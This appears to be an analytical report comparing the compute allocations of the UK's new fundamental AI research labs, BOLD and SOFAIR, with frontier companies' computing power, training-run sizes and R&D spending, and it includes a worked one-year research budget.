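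Long documents make the problem worse. Nearly all large language models use an architecture called the transformer, which compares each piece of text with every piece before it. Doubling the length of a document roughly quadruples the number of comparisons, and the model also has to keep more intermediate results in memory. An architecture that kept a fixed-size summary of the text would need much less memory, but it might lose a detail that matters later. Researchers have tried many such designs, and SOFAIR would have to find one that saves memory without losing too much accuracy.

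Developing a model can take a lot of computing power even if running it takes little. A team adapting a transformer can download one that a company has already trained. A new architecture usually cannot reuse that transformer's parameters, because they were set for different calculations, so SOFAIR will have to train many of its models from scratch. For a fair comparison, it will also need transformers of similar size trained on the same data.

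Most of this work suits Isambard-AI, since small models can each train on one GPU or one node. But a new architecture may run slowly at first because software hasn't been tuned for it, so a good idea could look bad in a comparison of training speed.

The final tests have to run on ordinary laptops and desktop computers, which AIRR does not have. These cost far less than the £25,000 limit on equipment. Their chips come from several manufacturers, so code that works only on Nvidia's GPUs would defeat part of the lab's purpose.

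### BOLD and new ways of learning

BOLD focuses mainly on how models learn. It combines five existing research groups at Oxford, UCL and Imperial College London into one lab of more than 80 researchers. In its first phase it plans to recruit 12 Fellows and 18 doctoral students, well above EPSRC's minimum of ten students. The University of Oxford's *Oxford to host new UK AI Research Lab* (2026) divides the programme into three "pillars", and each needs a different kind of computing.

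#### Beyond backpropagation

Backpropagation is the standard way to train a neural network. The program runs an example forward through the network's layers, measures the error in the answer, and works back from the last layer to the first to calculate how each parameter should change. It has to store the intermediate results of the forward pass until it has worked back through them, which takes a lot of memory. In a large training run, the GPUs also have to exchange these calculated changes constantly.

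BOLD is looking for methods that could use less computing power, memory and energy. The university doesn't specify these methods in its description, but evolution strategies are an established alternative that illustrates the possible gains. A program makes many copies of a model, each with small random changes to its parameters, and scores each copy on a task. It then moves the model's parameters towards the changes that scored best.

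Each copy only has to run forward. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that takes about 14 GB plus some working memory, compared with at least 112 GB for a common form of ordinary training. The computers also need to exchange little data. If they all generate the random changes from the same list of starting numbers, each can send a score of a few bytes instead of the 14 GB of corrections sent in ordinary training. In principle, computers in different cities could train one model together over ordinary internet connections.

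However, one score contains very little information about billions of parameters, so the program may need an enormous number of trials. It could therefore use more computing in total, even if it saves memory and communication. To find out, BOLD would have to compare the two methods at several sizes, including large ones.

This research is directly relevant to BOLD's interest in decentralised AI development, in which individuals, universities and other organisations would contribute to models that suit their own needs. They would struggle to do this if training required thousands of GPUs in one building.

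#### Working with people

BOLD's second pillar is AI that learns to work with people, including "co-scientists" that help researchers generate ideas and test hypotheses. Much of the computing power for this work will probably go to running models, because a system that learns from conversations or experiments has to produce many attempts before anyone can judge which were useful. BOLD can start from existing open models instead of training one from scratch.

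Work with human volunteers is harder to schedule on a supercomputer, because volunteers need the model to answer while they are present, and the job on Isambard-AI may still be waiting in the queue. BOLD could reduce the problem by collecting the conversations on a small rented system and then using Isambard-AI for the training. Simulated users would also avoid the wait, but a model that learns to please them may not help real users.

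#### Robots

The third pillar covers robots and other physical systems that must learn from limited data with limited onboard computing. Antoine Cully, who works on robotics and machine learning, leads Imperial's part of the lab.

Researchers often train a robot's controller, the program that decides how it moves, in simulation first. A GPU can simulate thousands of robots at once, and the controller may be a small network, so one or a few GPUs are often enough for a run. AIRR time can't replace the last stage, which is getting the finished controller to work on the robot's own chip, within the limits of its battery, and in a world that never quite matches the simulation.

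BOLD plans to release its training software, benchmarks, evaluation data and model weights (the trained parameters). This would let other groups check its results without paying to repeat the training.

### Why BOLD wants more than its allocation

BOLD's 2 million GPU hours a year come to about 25,000 for each of its 80 researchers, equivalent to fewer than three GPUs running all year. A newcomer with the maximum Gateway award has nearly five GPUs, but only for three months. Even a national lab's allocation can be small per researcher, though not everyone at BOLD will need a GPU all year.

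The University of Oxford wrote in the Fellows advert that BOLD was working towards capacity equivalent to 5,000 H100s, counting government and industry support. That is nearly the size of Isambard-AI. The guarantee supplies an average of 228, or less than 5% of the target. Renting the other 4,772 all year at the October 2026 price of $2.74 an hour would cost about £86 million, almost four times what BOLD could receive in cash over the five years after the assessment. The university did not say whether it meant 5,000 for continuous use or only for occasional large runs, which would cost much less.

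Foerster has argued that the UK cannot win "simply by trying to outspend the largest technology companies on data and compute". A target of 5,000 H100s is consistent with that argument, because research into cheaper training can be expensive. But the target suggests that BOLD's leaders see the government's computing hours as only a start.

Industry would have to provide most of the rest. At the September launch, the University of Oxford listed Nvidia, AMD, Iconic, Nscale and Era4 as collaborators and referred to "compute partnerships", but gave no amounts. Nscale is a British company that builds AI data centres and rents out computing. Samson Donick, a doctoral student who helped find industry support for the bid, expected the partnerships to let BOLD test many early ideas quickly and scale up the best. Computing from several suppliers could shorten the wait for GPUs, though BOLD's programmers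 would have to support more kinds of machine.

### Nvidia's $250 million pledge

On 14 October 2026 Nvidia pledged computing worth $250 million over five years for AI safety and security research in the UK. At $1.335 to the pound, that is about £187 million, three times the maximum public funding for the two labs. Both labs can expect to benefit, but most of the pledge is for other researchers.

Nvidia will give $50 million of computing a year, mainly to the wider UK research community, with a portion for BOLD, SOFAIR and Imperial College London (Times of Oman, *NVIDIA to invest USD 250 million in UK AI safety research*, 2026). According to Radar Digital's *Nvidia announces US$ 250 million for AI safety in the UK* (2026), Nvidia did not disclose how much each would get, and the pledge does not replace the government's money. A week after the pledge, Imperial's student newspaper reported that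 the university had not identified the projects or departments that would benefit (Carrillo, *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK*, 2026).

蘇 (2026) reports in *黃仁勳再出手！輝達5年捐2.5億美元 強化英國AI安全防線*, for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, that Nvidia will supply the computing through its cloud partners in the UK, on machines located there. At the time of the report, Nvidia had not yet settled the choice of suppliers, the technical design or the commercial terms, so the labs could not yet plan experiments around the computing.

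The research must be about the safety and security of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Nvidia's topics include secure agents, the security of open models and protection against real threats. Some of the work will use Nvidia's OpenShell, which is software for running agents securely, and its Sentry reference design. 蘇 reports that the labs' portion is for collaborations with Nvidia, which suggests joint projects more than a general allowance.

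Parts of both programmes fit these conditions. BOLD's work on AI that cooperates with people is close to agent safety, and Foerster welcomed the pledge as support for building in oversight from the start. SOFAIR plans to release open models, whose security is one of Nvidia's topics. A new architecture for home computers or a replacement for backpropagation would be harder to justify as safety research. The AIRR hours have no such restriction, so hour for hour they are more useful for the labs' central questions.

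At $2.74 an hour, the guaranteed 2 million GPU hours are worth about $5.5 million a year. Nvidia's $50 million pledge is nine times that, or four and a half times the allocation for both labs if SOFAIR has its own 2 million hours. At the same price, Nvidia's contribution would buy about 18 million H100 hours a year, equivalent to 2,083 GPUs running continuously. BOLD will not receive all of it, and even if it did, the lab would still have less than half of its target.

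Nvidia promised "most" of the computing to others, so BOLD, SOFAIR and Imperial share less than $25 million a year. The table shows what each would get if they split their portion equally.

| Portion for the three recipients | Value for each, per year | H100 hours for each, at $2.74 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.7 million | 0.6 million |
| 25% | $4.2 million | 1.5 million |
| just under 50% | $8.3 million | 3.0 million |
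| *AIRR guarantee, for comparison* | *$5.5 million* | *2 million* |

These splits are guesses, and the hours also depend on how Nvidia values its computing. If it uses advertised prices, which had a median of $3.53 an hour for an H100 in October, each dollar buys about a fifth fewer hours than in the table. Newer chips would cost more per hour but do more work in that time.

Nvidia's gift also fits awkwardly with one of UKRI's aims for the labs, which is to reduce the country's reliance on large technology providers and remote data centres. BOLD's biggest potential source of extra computing is the largest supplier of AI chips, working through commercial data centres. The problem is smaller if the labs publish their methods and test them on other companies' hardware. SOFAIR will need to do that anyway, but BOLD could easily end up with software that works best on the chips it was given.

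## How much computing power private frontier labs have

The largest AI data centre in the world could supply the 2 million GPU hours the lab is guaranteed for a full year in less than an hour and a half. This comparison overstates the lab's disadvantage, because companies use much of their computing to serve customers and have far more researchers to share the rest. By a rough estimate, OpenAI has between 30 and 300 times as much research computing per researcher as BOLD.

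### Counting different chips in H100 equivalents

Frontier labs use chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon and others, so a simple count of chips is a poor measure of their computing power. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI computing, converts the counts into H100 equivalents. Its *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100 and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100 equivalents.

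Each of Isambard-AI's GH200 chips contains one H100, so the whole machine is 5,448 H100 equivalents, and the guarantee is 228. Zenith's 576 GPUs are each about two and a half times as fast as an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, so they add roughly 1,450 H100 equivalents and bring AIRR's total to about 6,900.

The unit doesn't account for memory, the links between chips or the quality of the software, and Epoch AI warns that different chips have different strengths and weaknesses. These factors could matter a good deal when comparing two companies with similar computing power, but not when the gap is several thousandfold.

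### The largest data centres

Epoch AI estimates the size of data centres from satellite images, permits and knowledge of how companies build them. The table gives the five largest by computing power in late November 2026. The last column shows how long each would take to supply the lab's annual hours if all its chips were working.

| Data centre | Main users | H100 equivalents | Multiple of Isambard-AI | Time to supply 2 million hours |
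|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,475,000 | 271 | 1.4 hours |
| Stargate Abilene | OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 187 | 2.0 hours |
| New Carlisle | Anthropic | 818,000 | 150 | 2.4 hours |
| Prometheus | Meta | 770,000 | 141 | 2.6 hours |
| Fairwater Atlanta | OpenAI, Microsoft | 769,000 | 141 | 2.6 hours |

SpaceXAI, the part of SpaceX that develops the Grok models, owns Colossus 2 but shares it with Anthropic and Cursor, which makes coding software. The size of a site therefore doesn't reliably show how much computing power one company has.

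The gap is also widening. The computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, which expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million H100 equivalents at the start of 2028. The lab's allocation stays at 2 million hours a year. Even the government's planned expansion of AIRR to 420 AI exaFLOPS by 2030 comes to only a little over 100,000 H100 equivalents, if counted in the same way as Isambard-AI's 21 AI exaFLOPS. One American site, Colossus 1, had reached 100,000 by September 2024.

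### What each company uses

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total computing power that five companies were using at the end of 2025, wherever the chips were and whoever owned them. Epoch AI thinks each range has a 90% chance of containing the true figure.

| Developer | H100 equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range | Multiple of the guarantee | Multiple of Isambard-AI |
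|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1.25–2.19 million | 7,600 | 320 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1.01–2.55 million | 6,900 | 290 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 million | 5,200 | 220 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 million | 4,400 | 180 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 0.55–0.70 million | 2,700 | 110 |

The estimate for OpenAI has the firmest basis, because the company has disclosed that its computing needed 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted the power into numbers of chips using the mix that Nvidia was selling each year. It also made a separate estimate of 1.64 million H100 equivalents from OpenAI's spending on cloud computing, which was within 6% of the first result (Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026)). Both figures probably exclude the chips Microsoft uses to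 run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which might increase the total by as much as a quarter.

The estimate for Anthropic depends on a less reliable source, a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. That would be about three-quarters of OpenAI's power, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. The difference could be due to cheaper chips and rapid growth late in the year, or to an error in the memo.

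It is hard to work out how much of Google's and Meta's computing power goes to their AI labs. Google owns about 5 million H100 equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI, but it rents out a large part and uses some for its other products. In an earlier article, Epoch AI guessed that DeepMind used slightly under half of Google's total. The newer median estimate is closer to a third.

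These figures are also for installed chips, whereas the guarantee's 228 is an average based on hours of use. Large AI data centres typically draw 60 to 80% of their maximum power because of idle time and maintenance. If OpenAI's chips were busy for a similar share of the time, its computing power would be 4,600 to 6,100 times the guarantee, rather than 7,600 times. On the other hand, the estimates are a year old. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025, and the company has committed to spending three times as much on it in 2026.

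### The largest training runs

The largest training run with a public estimate is that of Grok 4, which SpaceXAI (then called xAI) released in 2025. Epoch AI puts it at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the efficiency of the Swiss Apertus run, the guarantee yields 2.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year, so training Grok 4 would take:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 2.25 × 10²⁴ ≈ 222 years

All of Isambard-AI, running without a break, would need a little over nine.

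Companies rarely publish the size of their training runs now, so there may well be larger ones than those known publicly. Epoch AI identified Grok 3, from February 2025, as the first model in its data to pass 10²⁶ FLOP, and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. A forum post, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, suggests that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, took 10 to 25 times as much computing power to train as the original GPT-4. The usual estimate for GPT-4 is about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would put the newer models between 2 × 10²⁶ and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

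The best available guide for 2026 is the trend in the training compute of frontier language models, which has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four to six. A model on that trend one year after Grok 4 would have used 2 to 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The machines for such a run exist, since a million H100s working for 90 days at 40% utilisation would perform 3.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The last row of the table is extrapolated from this trend and could be too high, because a company might choose to train a smaller model that costs less to run for customers.

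| Training run | FLOP | Years of the guarantee, at Apertus's efficiency | Years at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 9 | 7 |
| Grok 3, early 2025 | over 10²⁶ | over 44 | over 35 |
| Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5, late 2025 | 2–5 × 10²⁶ | 89–222 | 70–175 |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 222 | 175 |
| A mid-2026 model on the trend | 2–3 × 10²⁷ | 890–1,330 | 700–1,050 |

Over six years, the lab could do about two-thirds of the computing that went into a single model from 2023. That is too little to train a frontier model, but the more relevant problem is testing new ideas on a large enough scale to be convincing. A test run with 1% of Grok 4's compute would use more than two years of the lab's guaranteed computing power, while one with 0.1% would use less than three months of it.

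More computing power does not guarantee a better model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 had more training data than any earlier model, yet assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. This may be because xAI lacked some of its rivals' improvements in method. Finding those improvements also took a lot of computing power, because the companies run many experiments before committing to a large training run.

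### Spending on research and on customers

A frontier lab uses its computing budget for both research and development (R&D), which includes experiments and training new models, and inference, which means running finished models, mostly to answer customers' requests. Only the R&D portion is comparable with the Fundamental AI Research Lab's allocation.

Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for R&D in 2024 and $1.8 billion on running models for customers (inference). The R&D figure includes $2 billion for research, which is partly a guess because the reports gave $1 billion a year spread over "multiple years" and Epoch AI assumed two.

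By 2025, OpenAI split its cloud computing spending about evenly between inference and R&D. Its total bill that year was $16.3 billion. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, estimates that inference accounted for $8.4 billion, which leaves $7.9 billion for R&D. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026) relays a Financial Times report of a much larger R&D figure for that year, roughly $19 billion. R&D spending in company accounts normally includes salaries and other staff costs, so that figure is too broad to compare with GPU hours.

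| | Total computing | R&D | Serving customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | $5 billion | $1.8 billion |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16.3 billion | about $7.9 billion | $8.4 billion |
| OpenAI, 2026, planned | about $50 billion | up to $36 billion | $14.1 billion |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $6.8 billion | more than half | less than half |
| Anthropic, January to September 2026 | $18.8 billion | no published split | no published split |
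| The guarantee, one year | $5.5 million | all | none |

OpenAI's R&D figure for 2026 is the least certain in the table. It is Epoch AI's figure for the total minus Sacra's projection for inference, and the two may not count the same things. The trend is clearly upward, though, as The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* reports that the company expects training costs alone to reach nearly $440 billion by the end of the decade.

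Anthropic's figures for 2026 come from the documents for its planned stock market listing. Its computing and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of the year, nearly four times as much as a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). It spent another $9.863 billion in the third quarter alone, according to Sacra, which notes that the total includes more than the cost of serving customers. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) puts the company's commitments for future computing at roughly $800 billion.

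In 2025, OpenAI spent over 1,400 times as much on R&D computing as the lab's guaranteed computing is worth in a year, which is equivalent to spending that yearly value about every six hours.

Counting chips gives a much higher multiple. Half of OpenAI's 1.74 million H100 equivalents would be about 870,000 for R&D, or 3,800 times the guarantee. The difference is mainly because the chip count is for the last day of a year in which OpenAI's computing power more than quadrupled. If growth was steady, the average over the year would have been about 900,000 in total and 450,000 for R&D, just under 2,000 times the guarantee. OpenAI also seems to have paid about $2.07 per H100 equivalent per hour, less than the $2.74 used to value the lab's hours. After adjusting for both, the estimates from chips and from spending agree closely.

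### $2,400 of AI a day for each researcher

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, which looks like a direct measure of computing per researcher. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day. Over 250 working days, the median comes to $600,000 a year. BOLD's allocation is worth about $68,500 a year for each of its 80 researchers.

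The two sums measure different things. OpenAI's covers the use of finished models, mainly as agents that write code and run experiments for the researcher, but not the GPUs those experiments run on. An agent might use a few dollars' worth of AI to write a training script that runs on 500 GPUs for a week, which would cost $230,000 to rent.

List prices also overstate the cost to OpenAI, since they are what an outside customer would pay. Sacra gives the company's gross margin as 33%, so supplying $2,400 of AI may cost it $1,600 or less. The $2,400 figure will soon be out of date, because Emberson finds in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that researchers' use has recently been growing at that rate.

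The figure is more useful for estimating the cost of commercial AI agents, which AIRR does not cover, although the lab's researchers could run open models as agents on Isambard-AI. If all 80 people at BOLD used agents as heavily as OpenAI's median researcher and paid list prices, they would spend $48 million (£36 million) a year. BOLD's maximum government funding is £30 million over six years. Companies therefore have a second advantage, in research labour, which a count of GPUs does not measure.

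### Computing power per researcher

The fairest comparison for a research lab is R&D computing divided by the number of researchers. It leaves out the chips that serve OpenAI's roughly one billion users, and it allows for the difference in size. It requires four assumptions:

- half of OpenAI's computing goes to R&D, as it did in 2025;
- BOLD has 2 million GPU hours a year and divides them evenly among 80 researchers, which gives each 2.9 GPUs running all year;
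- an hour on any H100 equivalent does the same amount of work;
- OpenAI has between 1,000 and 4,000 researchers.

The last is the weakest, because it depends on which engineers count as researchers. The table therefore gives three cases, first using chips at the end of 2025 and then using spending over the whole year.

| Assumed researchers at OpenAI | H100 equivalents each | Multiple of BOLD | R&D computing each, 2025 | Multiple of BOLD |
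|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 870 | 305 | $7.9 million | 115 |
| 2,000 | 435 | 153 | $4.0 million | 58 |
| 4,000 | 218 | 76 | $2.0 million | 29 |

BOLD's position would look better with a narrower count of its staff. The count of 80 includes members of existing research groups, who may have other computing power and may spend only part of their time on the lab's work. If only the 12 Fellows and 18 doctoral students used the allocation, each would have 7.6 GPUs, and every multiple in the table would fall by nearly two-thirds.

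An average also doesn't show how much computing power a lab can move to an idea after an experiment succeeds. OpenAI can move 50,000 GPUs to one promising idea for a month. BOLD could in theory pool its hours too, but its entire annual allocation would run 50,000 GPUs for only 40 hours, and Isambard-AI has only a ninth as many GPUs. The gap is therefore wider for large-scale tests of new methods than for early experiments.

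The companies use some of their R&D computing to train the next product or make small improvements to existing designs, which has little to do with fundamental research. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's R&D computing in 2024 went to research and experiments and a smaller share to the final training of released models, but nobody outside the company knows how much of the research and experiments tested really new ideas. For the kind of work that BOLD and SOFAIR do, the gap could be much smaller than in the table.

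### How commentators judged the sums

Press criticism in 2026 was mostly about the UK's resources in general. Capacity's *UK launches £40m ‘Moonshot’ AI lab to challenge the US and China* (2026) asked whether Britain could realistically close the gap with the two countries. It said Britain had enough talent but had trailed both rivals in investment and suffered from scarce capital and "limited sovereign compute capacity". The article did not estimate what such a lab would need. When the government named the two winners in June, Saran's *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost* (2026) described the UK as recognising that it could not compete with big technology companies on cash and computing, and called its approach more "grassroots-based".

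The sums are small by industry standards. At OpenAI's 2025 rate of spending on research and development, the full £60 million for both labs would last about a day and a half.

The government and the labs' directors do not dispute this. Foerster says the UK cannot win by outspending the companies, and officials have emphasised people instead. Kedar Pandya, a director at EPSRC, based the case for the lab on "exceptional talent and world-leading university excellence", Capacity reported.

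This is a good answer to anyone who expected a British rival to OpenAI, because a small team can find an idea that makes training ten times cheaper, and such an idea would be valuable whoever found it. The answer is weaker if the companies are looking for the same idea, since they already invest heavily in more efficient methods and can test many more candidates with 30 to 300 times the computing power per researcher. The labs' best chance is probably in areas the companies neglect, and EPSRC asked applicants to choose such areas.

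Even BOLD's target of 5,000 H100s would give each researcher only about 62 GPUs. If OpenAI employed 2,000 researchers at the end of 2025, each had roughly seven times as many.

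## What research the allocation can support

With 2 million GPU hours a year, a lab could train one good open language model from scratch, or complete about 40 substantial research projects on smaller models. That is ample for inventing and screening new methods, but tight for showing that a method still works on a large model.

### Published projects measured against 2 million hours

The closest comparison is the Swiss model *Apertus*, whose final training run used three times as many GPU hours as the lab is allocated per year, on the same type of chip. At its peak, the run used 4,096 GPUs, three-quarters as many as Isambard-AI has.

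The next version needed less computing because the team trained the finished models further instead of starting again. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes this training, which used text, images and audio. The 8-billion-parameter model processed about 4 trillion more tokens (words or fragments of words) and the 70-billion one about 2 trillion. This took around 2 million GPU hours, the same as the lab's allocation for a year.

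Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is one of the strongest models whose developers have released everything, including the training data. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that the 32-billion-parameter version took 56 days on 1,024 H100s, from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished model. That is 1.38 million GPU hours, or 69% of the allocation. The true figure is slightly lower, because the main run used only half the cluster for the first nine and a half days.

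Olmo 3 used less than a quarter of the GPU hours that Apertus did, yet its base model scored 61.9 on the Olmo team's maths tests, compared with 39.7 for Apertus. Apertus was built with other aims, such as covering more than 1,800 languages, but the gap shows how much results depend on data and method as well as GPU hours.

The computing time used to train companies' open models ranges from slightly over a year of the lab's guarantee to many years of it. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists 2.1 million H100 hours for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The older DeepSeek-V3 cost $5.576 million in GPU time, as Ettinger and colleagues note, or 2.8 million hours at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed. Meta reported 30.84 million hours for Llama 3.1 405B, also an older model, which would take the lab more than 15 years.

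Adapting an existing model takes much less computing time. The same guide gives a figure of about 76,000 GPU hours for adapting Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama to South-East Asian languages. In 2025 UCL and Bangor University used Isambard-AI to adapt Nvidia's open Nemotron models to Welsh.

Many academic projects are smaller still. *LinMix* (2026), which tests a way of choosing the mix of training data, took about 51,000 hours on GH200s, including preliminary work and failed jobs. The model in *Puro-2B* (2026) took about 22,500 hours on RTX 5090s, consumer graphics cards. *OpenTSLM TeeMoE* (2026), on forecasting from data such as sensor readings, reports 300 hours for its main experiments. *MoE²-LoRA* (2026), on a cheaper way to adapt models, needed about 200 hours.

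| Project | GPU hours | Compared with 2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.84 million | 15.4 times |
| Apertus 70B, final run | about 6 million | 3 times |
| DeepSeek-V3, final run | 2.8 million | 1.4 times |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.1 million | 1.05 times |
| Apertus 1.5, further pretraining | about 2 million | equal |
| Olmo 3 32B | 1.38 million | 69% |
| Llama for South-East Asian languages | 76,000 | 3.8% |
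| *LinMix*, whole project | 51,000 | 2.6% |
| *Puro-2B* | 22,500 | 1.1% |
| *OpenTSLM TeeMoE* | 300 | 0.015% |
| *MoE²-LoRA* | 200 | 0.01% |

Even *MoE²-LoRA*, by the smallest of these teams, reports training each configuration only once, and cites the computing required as its reason for having no statistics on repeated runs. Running each one five times would have taken 1,000 GPU hours, or 0.05% of the lab's annual allocation.

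### The experiments before the final run

For large models, published hours usually cover one successful run. DeepSeek's total excludes its earlier research and trials. The 56 days for Olmo 3 exclude the time spent developing the training recipe, which the team did on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer before quickly applying the recipe to the larger one.

A whole project can use several times as much computing time as its main run. The Apertus 1.5 project had an allocation of 9 million GPU hours, four and a half times what its further pretraining used. The rest had to cover preparation, later training stages and related work. The ratio is smaller for *LinMix*, where the experiments in the paper took 34,000 hours and preliminary work and failures took another 17,000.

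Where a team gives only the size of a model and the amount of data, a standard rule provides an estimate of the computing:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Making the prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four.

Xu and colleagues measured 270 to 300 teraFLOPS per GH200 when training their 8-billion-parameter model. At 278 teraFLOPS, a GPU performs 10¹⁸ FLOP per hour, so the lab's annual allocation comes to 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a round figure within the range estimated earlier.

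The rule works fairly well on these machines. It predicts 6.3 million hours for Apertus 70B, which took about 6 million. For two of the models in *LinMix*, it predicts 192 and 1,920 hours, and the actual runs took 233 and about 1,700.

The rule puts the design experiments for the first Apertus at about 11,700 GPU hours, a surprisingly low 0.2% of the final run. The team trained a standard 1.5-billion-parameter model and four altered versions on 100 billion tokens each, at about 900 GPU hours per run. It then combined the successful changes in a 3-billion-parameter model and compared that with a standard one, which took another 3,600 hours. Testing the design at 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on the data from an earlier Olmo model took 3,600 more. The actual total was certainly higher, since the team also investigated ideas that it did not use.

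### A worked budget for one year

Suppose a team has 19 ideas for improving how language models learn, and wants to compare them with the standard method. It could start with models of 400 million parameters, trained on 8 billion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10⁸) × (8 × 10⁹) = 1.92 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about 19 GPU hours

Testing each method with four settings and five random starting points would take 400 runs in total. The team would then drop the weaker methods at each step and test the rest on larger models.

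| Step | Runs | Parameters | Tokens per run | GPU hours per run | Total GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen 19 ideas and the standard method | 400 | 400 million | 8 billion | 19 | 7,700 |
| Compare the best five with the standard | 60 | 1.5 billion | 100 billion | 900 | 54,000 |
| Test scaling of the best two and the standard | 12 | 3 billion | 300 billion | 5,400 | 64,800 |
| Test scaling of the best one and the standard | 4 | 7 billion | 1 trillion | 42,000 | 168,000 |
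| Train one large model | 1 | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | 1,056,000 | 1,056,000 |
| Reserve for failures, evaluation and later training | | | | | 649,500 |
| **Total** | | | | | **2,000,000** |

The first 476 runs take less than 15% of the year's hours. A lab could screen hundreds more ideas without much effect on the total, so at that stage the limit is how many good ideas its researchers have and how fast they can program them. The last run takes more than half of the year's hours.

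The large run deliberately copies the size and data of Olmo 3 32B. The Allen Institute has published that model's data, code and results, so the team would not have to use another million hours training a standard model for comparison. The Apertus team saved time in the same way when it tested its design on the earlier Olmo data.

The reserve is about a third of the budget, the same proportion that unreported work took in *LinMix*, but it may be too small. Restarts, saving and stalls lowered the effective speed of the 70-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5 run by roughly 30%. With the same losses, the large run in this budget would take 1.5 million hours and leave only about 200,000 in reserve. If the new method also ran at half the normal speed because its software was new, that run alone would need more than the whole year's hours.

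The large run would also be hard to schedule. On 1,024 GPUs, nearly a fifth of Isambard-AI, it would take 43 days without interruptions, which is not always possible on a shared machine. At Alps, the Swiss supercomputer, another project needed the entire system for about two weeks during the Apertus 1.5 campaign, and the Apertus team had to continue training at night and at weekends.

A more cautious lab would train models no larger than 7 billion parameters. Training one of that size on the 5.93 trillion tokens used for Olmo 3 7B would take about 249,000 hours, and the lab could again compare its results with a published model. That would leave nearly 1.5 million hours for other work. Those hours matter to a lab like BOLD, which has about 80 researchers and three separate programmes, because the budget in the table covers only one line of research.

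### Many influential methods were cheap to invent

The best evidence that 2 million hours is enough comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), a study of whether limits on computing would slow AI progress. Barnett listed 36 innovations in pretraining, the main stage of training, that Meta used for Llama 3 or DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett added up the computing used to train all the models in the original paper's experiments and, where possible, noted the speed of the hardware.

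About half of the innovations needed no more computing than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. A limit of eight H100s would also have allowed about half of them. Nine used a negligible amount of computing, mostly because they rearranged a calculation without changing the answer, so a few short tests were enough.

The last column of this table converts some of Barnett's estimates into GH200 hours at 10¹⁸ FLOP per hour.

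| Innovation | Purpose | FLOP | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, 2017 | adjusting parameters during training | 1.76 × 10¹⁹ | 18 |
| Transformer, 2017 | the architecture of most language models | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 40 |
| FlashAttention, 2022 | faster comparison of tokens | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 620 |
| Grouped-query attention, 2023 | lower memory use when running a model | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 1,900 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws, 2022 | balancing model size and data | 1.05 × 10²³ | 105,000 |
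| DeepSeekMoE, 2024 | using only part of the model for each token | 1.19 × 10²³ | 119,000 |
| Multi-token prediction, 2024 | predicting several tokens at once | 3.85 × 10²³ | 385,000 |

Multi-token prediction used the most compute of the 36 entries, and it would still take less than a fifth of the lab's allocation for a year. The 36 total about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the lab could repeat every experiment counted in the study in roughly 1.5 million GPU hours. Universities produced seven of the 36, and six of those would have taken fewer than 1,000 GPU hours each.

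Some of the methods needed many GPUs at once, even if only briefly. The most demanding used the equivalent of about 480 GH200s, roughly twice the lab's average of 228 but less than a tenth of Isambard-AI's GPUs.

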